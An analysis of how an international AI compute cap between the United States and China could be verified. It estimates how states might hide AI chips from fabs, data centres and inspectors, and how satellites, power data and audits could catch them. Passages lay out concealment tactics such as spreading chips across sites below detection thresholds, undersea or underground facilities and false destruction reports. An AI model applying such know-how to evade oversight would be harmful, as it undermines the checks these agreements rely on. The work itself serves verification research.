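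The American Enterprise Institute wants to control chipmaking machines by their technical performance, refuse sales to China by default, and restrict the servicing of machines already there. A rule for the whole country also makes sense for a compute cap, because it applies no matter which Chinese company claims to be the buyer. Restricting servicing has a drawback for inspectors, because a foreign engineer who repairs a machine knows where it is and how heavily the fab uses it. If these visits stop, the machines will probably break down more often, but the manufacturer will know less about where they are.

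Building and equipping a new fab usually takes at least two years, and SMIC's production time adds about eight months. A state that broke ground on the first day of an agreement would therefore wait nearly three years for its first hidden chips, and early yields would probably be poor. It could save time by starting before the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but warn that this could change as governments recognise what advanced AI means for their power.

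A quicker option would be to convert an existing fab. Outsiders would know about the building but not about the AI chips, as with the SMIC sites whose owners had told American suppliers that they would make only less advanced products. Inspectors would therefore have to visit every fab with suitable machines, which is more than the 20 or so that make the best AI chips today. The draft agreement's definitions are broad. It counts chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes as advanced, and its list of manufacturing equipment includes machines for etching, testing and packaging as well as lithography.

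Specialist staff may be harder to replace than machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest checking that these people are not working on covert national projects. If 50 experienced process engineers left SMIC within a few months and none appeared at another known company, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. But governments would then be monitoring the careers and movements of people who had done nothing wrong. Employers would dislike this, and the engineers might dislike it just as much.

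A Chinese inspector looking for an undeclared American fab would have some of the same clues. The United States also buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that would have a record of the sales. But American companies make many of the machines for etching, depositing and inspecting layers, and China could not get their sales records without the US government's help. China would probably learn more from planning documents and local newspapers.

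### What the Shenzhen prototype suggests about secrecy

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Its sources said that the team finished the machine in early 2025, after about six years of work, and that some recruits used false names. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

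The public therefore learned about the machine within a year of its completion but several years after work began. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner. If an undeclared fab stayed secret for six years from the start of construction, it could produce chips for more than three of those years, making over 800,000 H100e at a rate of 280,000 a year.

A fab would probably be harder to hide than this laboratory. A small group can work on a prototype in one building for years, but a fab needs regular supplies of chemicals, wafers and memory, and has to send its dies somewhere for packaging. More people would know about it, and under an agreement foreign inspectors would be looking for it, whereas nobody had a right to inspect the laboratory in Shenzhen.

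However, Reuters could only report a project that leaked. Some Chinese chip projects may have stayed secret for longer, and one known case can't show how common they are. The laboratory had also recruited people who used to work abroad, so former colleagues could have noticed that they had gone. A later project staffed entirely from Chinese companies might leave fewer such traces.

The prototype also matters because the search for undeclared fabs relies heavily on records of foreign sales of lithography machines. If China can manufacture its own, inspectors will no longer be able to use those records to estimate the maximum number of fabs it can equip, and they will have to watch the Chinese factories that make the machines. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their approach depends on whether other ways of making chips become viable, and they particularly worry that highly capable AI could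 help develop them. An agreement would be much easier to verify if it were reached before Chinese EUV machines enter regular production.

### Whether governments would let the inspectors in

Fabs hold highly valuable trade secrets, and some also make chips for weapons. An inspector from a rival country could learn how a company achieves its yields, who its customers are and which machine it depends on most. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of chip plants among the methods that require a government's consent. If the government refuses, its rivals can use only methods that don't need its consent, such as satellites and intelligence, and these can't count the dies in a scrap store.

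*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* predicts that states will be less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart largely set this problem aside by assuming global political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Their ratings show what governments could do with that much political will, and aren't evidence that a government would admit inspectors today.

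Inspections would be less intrusive if the inspectors stayed at the gate. Scher and Thiergart propose this for data centres and cite the START nuclear treaty, which provided for continuous monitoring of this kind at missile factories. At a fab, inspectors at the gate wouldn't see the machines or process recipes. But a missile is too large to leave a factory unnoticed, while the dies for 72,000 chips would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors would have to search every bag, waste container and machine sent away for repair. They also couldn't tell whether a crate of scrap contained working dies.

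A fab could instead admit inspectors but hide its process from them. It could cover the machines, provide blurred photographs of wafers and let inspectors count boxes. Baker and colleagues favour technologies that let a verifier check a claim without seeing the confidential data behind it. But die yield is both the most sensitive number and the most useful one. In the earlier example, knowing the exact die yield reduced the error in estimated output more than knowing the exact wafer count did. The US could also use SMIC's yield to judge how well its export controls were working, so China has a reason to protect that figure even if it has no hidden chips.

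A third proposal is to build the checks into the chips. Remote location checks would reveal only roughly where a chip is, and inspectors would need fewer visits to data centres. But each side would have to trust that the other's manufacturers had not added a secret way round the checks. Scher and Thiergart say this could require mutual evaluation of chip designs and tests of the finished chips, which could mean inspectors needing access to the fab again.

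An agreement could also treat a refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation for presuming that a state that won't cooperate is hiding something. This presumption gives a state a reason to admit inspectors, though North Korea accepted the suspicion and kept its waste sites closed. The draft agreement's Executive Council approves challenge inspections and takes all proactive decisions by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, those rules would let either government veto an inspection of its own suspected fab.

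Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. They accept this risk because they believe unrestrained development of superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that considered the danger smaller might insist that foreign inspectors stay at the factory gate, but it would then have to accept the same limit on its own inspectors abroad.

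## What observers would see if chips left data centres

When chips leave a known data centre, outsiders can compare the site before and after, which they can't do for chips diverted at the factory because those never reach a known site. Observers may know how much electricity the building used last year, how many cooling units stood beside it and which companies rented its machines, and they can look for changes. A government can't alter satellite pictures in a foreign company's archive as it could a fab's logs, so outsiders could use them to study a site that its owner emptied before filing the first declaration.

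### Signs at the original site

Different people would notice a removal in different ways. The times below are rough judgements.

| Sign | Who could observe it | How soon | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power draw | Grid operator, or inspectors with meters | Minutes to hours | Maintenance, or less work from customers |
| Less heat, idle cooling fans | Infrared cameras on drones, aircraft or satellites | Next clear view, often days | Cold weather or a quiet night |
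| Empty racks | Staff, or inspectors inside the building | Same day for staff, next visit for inspectors | An upgrade to newer chips |
| Freight | Cameras at the gate, or a satellite passing at the right moment | During the move | Deliveries and repairs |
| Lost customer capacity | Companies that rent the chips | Hours to weeks | An outage, or the owner using the chips itself |
| Staff knowledge | Technicians, drivers and managers | At once, though they may never report it | A move to another declared site |

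A fall in power draw is the quickest sign, but the grid operator sees it first, and China's main grid operators are state-owned, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters. The power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose for declared chips would also help to reveal a removal, since a missing chip draws no power.

Customers would quickly notice if the chips they rent were removed, but many large sites have only one user, which may also be the owner. The public often doesn't know who that user is. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks large AI data centres, notes that deals between AI companies and the firms that rent them computing power are often secret.

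Staff would know the most about chips leaving a data centre. Baker and colleagues count hundreds of named contributors to some leading AI models, and note that such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. Those workers would have to unplug the servers, but they might not find the order strange, because operators routinely move equipment.

None of these signs proves much alone. Maintenance lowers a site's power use but doesn't involve lorries taking servers away, and a site that loses a customer still has full racks. Among innocent explanations, only an upgrade or an honest move would produce nearly all the signs together, and in both cases the owner should be able to show inspectors where the old chips went.

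An operator could also move chips from the declared part of a site to a hidden room in the same building, and the total power draw and heat would stay the same. Inspectors would therefore have to check the building's layout, as they would at a fab, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing so during construction.

### Moving half of Colossus

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 Nvidia chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 households. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice what an H100 draws by itself, because servers, networking and cooling also need power.

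If xAI moved 100,000 of these chips and ran them just as hard elsewhere, about 150 MW of demand would shift from one site to another. The grid operator would almost certainly notice the change at either site, since it equals the demand of 125,000 households. At eight chips to a server and 100 servers to a lorry, the move would take 125 lorry loads, or about nine a day for two weeks. Removing 5,000 chips would be much easier to overlook, because it would take six or seven lorries and lower the site's power draw by only 7.5 MW, or 2.5 percent.

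An ordinary satellite picture might not reveal even the larger removal. Analysts usually estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, which would still be there after half the chips were gone. An observer who counted fans would estimate 300 MW both before and after. To detect the change, the observer would have to check whether the fans were running or measure the heat leaving the building.

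### What satellites, permits and grid data have shown

Epoch AI has the best-documented public record of real data centres. It learns of sites from news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish data centres from warehouses. When it read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

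To estimate the computing power inside, Epoch AI starts with the cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the same building implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

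Most estimates are less exact. Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another estimate, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so estimates for new sites could be less accurate. Its further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site using 300 MW means between about 214 and 420 MW.

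Even if an infrared camera could measure the heat from Colossus to within the same factor of 1.4, a 150 MW load would give readings between 107 and 210 MW. Observers could only just distinguish a half-empty Colossus from a full one, and they would probably miss the removal of a tenth of its chips. Repeated measurements of the same site would be better at detecting removals, since many of the errors would be the same each time.

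Published infrared evidence is limited. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating, which is easier than measuring whether it is running at half load. Flying the drones also requires access to the airspace, which a foreign government is unlikely to get without an agreement.

Permits can help to show what a site was like before any chips left. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list the generators, the buildings and the owner. But removing chips requires no such permit. Epoch AI also cites announcements by MISO, an American grid operator, of large new loads in 2024. These help to locate planned data centres but do not show how much power a site uses from hour to hour.

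Epoch AI can also misread overhead images. It first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious fans outside, so overhead images would reveal little about whether chips had been removed.

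The last step, estimating chips from power, adds more uncertainty because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole Omaha site had about 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so computing power would reach about four and a half times its 2026 level while electricity use grew by two-thirds. Such an upgrade could easily hide the removal of chips, because new chips would fill the racks and restore the power draw, and the operator would have an ordinary reason to remove the old ones.

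In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners generally weren't trying to hide them. The 46 percent is therefore a better guide to what a Chinese observer could learn about American sites than to what an American observer could learn about a secret Chinese one. Rival governments might also want to check such estimates for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model privately, while Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed guidance on how to read the images.

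### Data centres that were already idle

A removal is harder to notice if the chips were mostly idle. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips like those in Colossus, customers are using only a fifth of them, and an idle chip and its share of the building draw a fifth as much power as a busy one. The 20,000 busy chips then need 30 MW and the 80,000 idle ones 24 MW. Removing all the idle chips would cut the site's power draw from 54 to 30 MW, whereas removing 80,000 busy chips would cut it by 120 MW. If the owner had already switched the idle chips off, removing them would not change the power draw, and no customer would complain.

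Low use would hide the removal of the 80,000 chips from the original site, but running them at full power elsewhere would take 120 MW at the new one. Inspectors could also ask the owner to run every declared chip at full load for an hour. The site would draw 150 MW if all the chips were there, but only 30 MW if just the 20,000 busy ones remained. Inspectors would still want to look in the racks, because other machines could draw the same power.

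How far this matters in China depends on how busy its data centres are, but public sources are better at showing how many exist. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the policy group SCSP, identified 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, 106 of them operational and 101 only announced. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Local governments subsidise renting computing power, and Shanghai pays 10 percent of the cost for companies that train large models on chips in the city. These subsidies don't show whether chips are idle, because a city might offer them either to find customers for its data centres or to help small companies that can't afford scarce chips.

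Advertised capacity is also a poor baseline for judging whether chips have been removed. Strider and SCSP found figures for 94 of the operational sites, which add up to more than 350,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). That equals about 354,000 H100e if the figures are for 16-bit numbers, and about twice as much by their conversion if the figures are for 32-bit numbers, but the sources often didn't specify which. For sites built in phases, they counted the largest planned capacity, so an outsider relying on these totals could mistake a hall that the owner never filled for one that the owner had emptied. A government that had emptied a hall could also claim it was never filled, and inspectors would need old delivery records or former staff to disprove this.

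### One large destination or many small ones

Chips are useful to a secret project only if somebody plugs them in again. The table shows how the 100,000 chips from Colossus might be spread out, assuming each draws 1.5 kilowatts.

| Destinations | Chips at each | Power at each | Usefulness |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150 MW | Suitable for a single large training run |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15 MW | Suitable for training across sites, with some loss |
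| 20 | 5,000 | 7.5 MW | Much the same, with more sites to connect |
| 6,250 | 16 | 24 kW | Slow for training, better for running finished models |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. On that basis, observers should find the single site and could find the ten medium ones, but might miss the twenty smaller ones. Smaller sites also look more like ordinary buildings, so observers would have many more buildings to check.

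Scher and Thiergart also consider power use too low to expose a secret data centre of 5,000 H100s, which they calculate would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW when they wrote in 2024, so a state might not need to build a new one. They advise governments to keep AI chips out of sensitive military sites, where inspections would be much harder to arrange.

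Spreading the chips out makes them less useful for training, because they must constantly exchange corrections to the model, and they do this much faster inside one building than over the internet. In distributed training, each site works on a different part of the data and exchanges corrections with the others less often. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for states. They give the example of 100,000 chips split among 20 sites, and argue that a government would not be deterred even if costs rose by 30 percent, a figure they assume for the sake of argument.

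The smallest sites would not have to register under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which originally required registration only for clusters above 16 H100e. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the rule now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Because each Huawei 910C has 128 gigabytes, an unregistered cluster could contain at most ten of them, compared with 20 under the old rule.

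MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites. These numbers come from a simulator that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI's other argument, which doesn't depend on the simulator, is that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and the government could not be sure that every technician who visited them would keep quiet. An inspector who found one site might also be able to trace its connections to the rest. With 20 sites, far fewer people could reveal the secret, so moderate dispersal is probably the hardest for outsiders to detect.

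Improvements in energy efficiency help a state hide new chips more than chips removed from old data centres. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, a new site with half of Colossus's computing power would need only about 62 MW after three years, while chips taken from Colossus in 2025 would still need 150 MW.

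A state could also hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that such a site could train models on 100,000 H100e, but only under demanding conditions. Infrared would rarely detect it except in very shallow or calm water. Observers would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because few companies make the pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. China already has an openly announced undersea centre off Hainan. Strider and SCSP put its capacity at 2,000 petaflops. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 2,000 H100e, and a site for 100,000 would have to be 50 times as large.

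Old mines and excavated caverns are more practical than undersea sites because technicians can reach the machines and a government can pass off the digging as civil engineering or mining. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that underground sites may be easier to detect than undersea ones after completion, but that their construction is easier to hide. Underground sites would still have to get rid of the heat from the chips.

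### Searching for sites or following chips

Researchers differ over how much to rely on finding data centres. Epoch AI describes the massive chillers at large sites as hard to hide in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily hide the difference between cooling for AI chips and cooling for ordinary servers. They are considering clusters of about 5,000 chips, while Epoch AI is writing about sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts, so both could be right.

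Scher and Thiergart recommend putting most of the effort into following chips from the factory. They argue that small sites are hard to find and that an agreement would regulate the chips themselves. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large site would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, and some of those buildings hold government secrets. The chip supply chain has few companies to watch. They also recommend monitoring data-centre construction.

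Baker and colleagues also treat satellite searches as a supplement to their six main layers of verification, along with infrared images, public information and inspections of suspected sites. A state could evade these methods even if inspectors used them well. Intelligence agencies, which are one of the main layers, could look for hidden sites too. The supplements can make the main layers more effective. For example, a state that builds under the sea to avoid satellites may have to hire one of a few specialist companies, whose employees could report it.

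Following chips works well for those that inspectors have registered, but much less well for Chinese-made chips from before an agreement, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can put it under a chain of custody. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat detecting hidden capacity as a separate task, and expect it to be the first control to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the data centres for only 15 percent. In their view, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement if they could bring all new chips under control. That also assumes that nobody later removes chips from declared sites, so inspectors would have to keep counting the chips there.

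### Chips reported as destroyed

In the earlier example, the state covered a removal by reporting 25,000 H100e as destroyed instead of 20,000. That raised the apparent loss from 1.7 to 2.1 percent of the opening stock. Inspectors couldn't reject the higher figure from records alone, because failure rates depend on the chips' age and how heavily they were used.

Inspectors could expose the false report by watching the destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If owners had to keep broken chips in a sealed store until inspectors arrived, a fifth of the 25,000 chips on the list would be missing. A random sample of 20 from the list would then include at least one missing chip about 99 percent of the time.

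An upgrade might retire 25,000 chips at once, and the owner would need to store them or send them to another declared site. At one minute per chip, a single inspector could check all the serial numbers in about ten working weeks. The owner might replace diverted chips with empty cases or cheaper chips carrying copied serial numbers, so inspectors would also have to open some of the packages and compare the dies inside with the manufacturer's records before anyone crushed them.

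Inspectors can't witness destruction that took place before the agreement. If a government claimed to have scrapped 50,000 of Nvidia's A100s, it would be asking its rivals to leave the equivalent of nearly 16,000 H100s out of the opening stock. A recycling company's invoices might support the claim, but a domestic recycler is subject to the same government. If such records are missing, it is safer to count the chips as undeclared stock until the government produces them or proves they are gone.

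## Models of how much compute could stay hidden

A government deciding whether to sign a compute cap needs to know how much compute its rival could hide across all routes. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate this for Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. Its forecasters worried about a covert project, a secret AI programme running on chips that a state has kept out of the count.

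### The estimate and its conditions

A reader quotes the estimate from a supplement to the scenario in a comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post. The forecasters are 80 percent confident that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of a deal without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips.

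The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does it competently. A year is too short to build a fab. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged chip, so only wafers started in the first four months would be finished before the deal. The rest of the hidden stock would have to come from chips already in production, stored components, imports and existing data centres.

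It also assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently. According to Astral Codex Ten, America has extra foresight and determination in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and cheat when it suits them. The range therefore describes a well-run American search, and a real one could go worse. An 80 percent range usually leaves about a 10 percent chance of a result above it. If the chance of competent execution is 60 percent, and China otherwise has even odds of hiding more than 1.4 percent, the overall chance of exceeding 1.4 percent is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 percent.

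"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding test. In 1992, inspectors had good reason to disbelieve North Korea within three months, but they could not say how much plutonium was missing. A covert project might still count as hidden in this estimate if the US government had good reason to disbelieve the country but could not say how much was missing.

The AI Futures Project calls the model its current best guess. Many team members had different intuitions while writing it, and they remain substantially uncertain. No government has run such a regime, so they had no past results to test their judgement against.

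### How the published figures fit together

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. One branch follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. The table converts the published figures to a common scale, assuming that China holds 15 percent of the world's computing power. The world had 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, and estimates of China's stock imply a share of about 13 percent (Epoch AI) or 19 percent (ChinaTalk).

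| Figure | H100e hidden | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low end of the quoted range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 percent of China's own chips | 450,000 | 0.23% | 1.5% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Quoted median | 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 5% |
| High end of the quoted range | 2,800,000 | 1.4% | 9.3% |

Forecasters expected 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found, and Astral Codex Ten concludes that at least that share of China's chips would be in data centres open to American auditors. The other 1.5 percent is more likely to be a share of a worldwide total, perhaps the top of the range rounded up, because 1.5 percent of China's own stock would be less than a third of the quoted median. An American government therefore shouldn't assume that China would hide only 1.5 percent of its chips. At the median, China would have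 hidden about one chip in 20, or about one in seven if it held only 5 percent of the world's computing power, as Epoch AI's data on chip owners suggest.

The high end is also large by today's standards. ChinaTalk reports two independent estimates that put China's entire stock at roughly 2.8 million H100e, but describes them as unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied to the reader that the 1.5 million figure is "before accounting for detection". That probably explains why the scenario's covert project is only a third as large. Diverting the chips is a separate task from running them without anyone noticing, and a state would have to do both.

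Running the chips might be the harder task. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus needed, 1.5 million H100e would draw 2,250 MW. If all the chips were new in 2029 and efficiency had kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, they would draw about 700 MW. To keep every site below 10 MW, the size above which satellites reliably detect data centres, China would need between 70 and 225 sites. The scenario's forecasters considered a covert programme under a hydroelectric dam, where electricity would be plentiful.

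### Where the hidden chips would come from

The quoted range is a single total with no breakdown by source. It presumably includes chips that China made, imported or took out of data centres. A rough calculation can show how large the domestically made share would have to be.

The world's stock would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year to reach 200 million H100e by the start of 2029. If China's stock grew at the same rate to 30 million, and few chips wore out, it would have acquired about 17 million in the last year before the deal. To hide 1.5 million, it would have to divert about 9 percent of that year's supply, or about 16 percent at the high end of the range. An outside observer calculating production from factory inputs would probably miss either amount.

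Suppose instead that half of the year's supply were imported and that American investigators could trace every imported chip. China would then have to hide about 17 percent of its own production to reach the median, compared with 9 percent if all of the supply were Chinese-made. The shift from imports to domestic chips therefore makes the estimate depend more on factory records, even if China's total supply stays the same.

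Older imports could add to the hidden stock. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025, which equals 0.15 to 0.8 percent of the scenario's world stock in 2029. If American investigators could trace none of these chips and they all still worked, China would exceed the low end of the quoted range before diverting any new chips. So competent execution must include finding many of the smuggled chips.

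The quoted range applies to the day the deal starts, so it covers output that China understated beforehand but not output diverted afterwards. Astral Codex Ten treats later diversion as largely solved, since auditors would be in the factories. But the factories would be producing far more than before, so the audits would need to be very accurate. If a country starts with 10 million H100e and its total stock doubles every year, it will add 70 million in three years. Diverting 5 percent of that would give it 3.5 million, more than twice the quoted median for the day the deal starts. Diverting 0.5 percent would give it 350,000.

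### What would change the result most

The same rough calculation can show how the hidden stock changes with the assumptions. It starts with a country that holds 15 percent of the world's computing power and hides about 9 percent of what it acquires in the last year before the deal, which matches the quoted median. The calculation is only illustrative, and the forecasters' own model may give different results when the assumptions change.

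| Assumption changed | H100e hidden | Share of world stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Two-year head start | 2.1 million | 1.1% |
| Three-year head start | 2.4 million | 1.2% |
| Country holds 5 percent of world stock | 0.5 million | 0.25% |
| Observers have genuine factory records | 2.1 million | 1.1% |
| Observers can only calculate from outside | 11.6 million | 5.8% |

In the last two rows, the country hides as much of the year's supply as it can without crossing the earlier detection thresholds, which are about 12 percent with full records and two-thirds with outside calculation alone. It could therefore hide more than five times as much when observers lack the records, though even full records might not expose the quoted median. The table probably exaggerates this difference for China, because observers could trace some of its imports through foreign sellers even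 without Chinese records.

When the stock of chips more than doubles each year, a head start two years longer adds surprisingly few, because most of the chips are less than a year old. It would add more in a slower-growing industry. With nearly three years in total, China could also finish a secret fab, prepare hidden data centres and make its false records more consistent.

The amount that could stay hidden also depends on how strong the evidence must be. The 12 percent threshold is two standard deviations, a discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce about once in 40 declarations. A president who had to accuse China in public might want three. With full factory records, that stricter standard would raise the amount that could stay hidden from 2.1 to about 3.2 million H100e. With outside calculation only, three standard deviations would about equal the whole year's output, so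 even a declaration of zero would barely reach the threshold. In that case, observers would need a defector, an intercepted message or the chips themselves.

The quoted estimate applies only to Chinese cheating. In the same calculation, a United States with 70 percent of the world's computing power would acquire about 81 million H100e in the last year before the deal, and could hide 1.5 million by diverting less than 2 percent of them. Astral Codex Ten says China would know where almost all of America's chips were, but even a very small percentage error in the American count could be larger than the median Chinese covert project.

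### How far behind a covert project would be

The forecasters accept that some chips would stay hidden but argue that a covert project would be slow. They mainly worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make this process 6 times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how quickly AI software is improving now.

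If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with r times less computing power is slower by a factor of:

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r)

Applying this to the scenario's numbers gives the following results.

| Covert project | Compared with | Times less compute | Slowdown | Using 3.5 to 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 million H100e | 100 million | 67 | 26 | 10–44 |
| 500,000 H100e | 100 million | 200 | 62 | 18–120 |
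| 1.5 million H100e | 25 million | 17 | 9 | 5–13 |

The 100 million H100e in the first two rows is all the computing power used for AI research in the scenario. If the intelligence explosion took one year with that much compute, the larger covert project would need about 26 years. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade, although both results come from the same group's modelling.

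The last row compares the covert project with a single company that has a quarter of that research computing power. If the company took a year to get through the explosion, the covert project would need about nine. How reassuring the result is therefore depends partly on whether the starting time refers to one company or the whole industry. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the forecasters say a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the visible ones. That would be true in every row, but a government worried about a secret superintelligence would care how many years the covert project took as well as which project finished first.

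A covert project could also save time by stealing the visible projects' work. A thief who copied an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would get the model without having to train it. The project could also use distillation, which trains a new model on a better model's answers. The AI Futures Project lists preventing weight theft and limiting the gains from distillation among the problems that need more research. In the scenario, the two governments resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident in their protections. The forecasters say that date could slip, but the plan depends to some extent on the governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent theft.

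### Whether better algorithms would make it dangerous

A hidden stock of chips becomes more useful when somebody finds a more efficient way to train AI. With a tenfold improvement, 500,000 H100e could do work that previously needed 5 million. If everyone has the new method, the covert project doesn't gain on its rivals, but it may still get closer to building something dangerous.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread about the scenario, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm good enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish. Another participant thought such a discovery unlikely, arguing that roughly 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. A third pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if the US and Chinese governments both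 knew the algorithm, since each could run it on hidden chips.

One commenter in the thread replied that the criticism was overstated and that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The plan also makes research public. Another commenter reported that Romeo, a co-author of the plan, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because transparency alone could not be relied on to achieve it.

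A sceptic in the thread thought regulators could slow progress by no more than a factor of two, because they would have to judge whether a small change to a training method was dangerous while also dealing with complaints about everything else companies do. The sceptic trusted governments much more to control GPUs (the processors used as AI chips), fabs and lithography machines, because these are physical objects.

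The same disagreement appears in the comments on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post. The reader who quoted the range noted that a human brain may do about as many operations per second as one H100, so 1.5 million H100e might be enough to run a great many fast artificial minds. A member of the project replied that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't, which is why Plan A deliberately expands the legal computing stock and tries to hold back algorithms. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. It would have only a small fraction of the legal projects' chips, which might slow it a great deal or very little, depending on whether the relevant experiments have to be large. The AI Futures Project treats that as an open question. It also suggests encouraging algorithms that work well only at large scale, which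 would help legal projects but not hidden ones.

Tom Davidson, whose criticism the follow-up post summarises, calls the extra computing power from expanding the legal stock "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect it to an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Limiting total computing power instead would reduce that danger, and the forecasters think it might be easier to enforce. But a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would be 7.5 percent of a world stock of 20 million, ten times its share in the scenario.

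In the AI Futures Project thread about a proposal to dismantle the world's fabs, one of the forecasters argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one in a world where everyone else had given up advanced chips. By 2040, the project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The forecaster wasn't sure which plan would be safer.

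Astral Codex Ten argues that either kind of deal could last only until someone can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university. After that, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat, and governments that don't trust each other could no longer rely on inspections. The 1.4 percent that seemed tolerable at the start of an agreement could then be far too much.

### Wear, espionage and deterrence

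Chips wear out, and a covert project that lost access to the factories could not easily replace them. The sceptic in the AI Futures Project thread thought most GPUs probably break after about five years of use. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a constant rate, about 550,000 of 1.5 million would still work after five years and 200,000 after ten. In total, the original chips would do only as much work as the full stock running for five years. That would be a serious problem for a project that needed the full stock for more than a decade.

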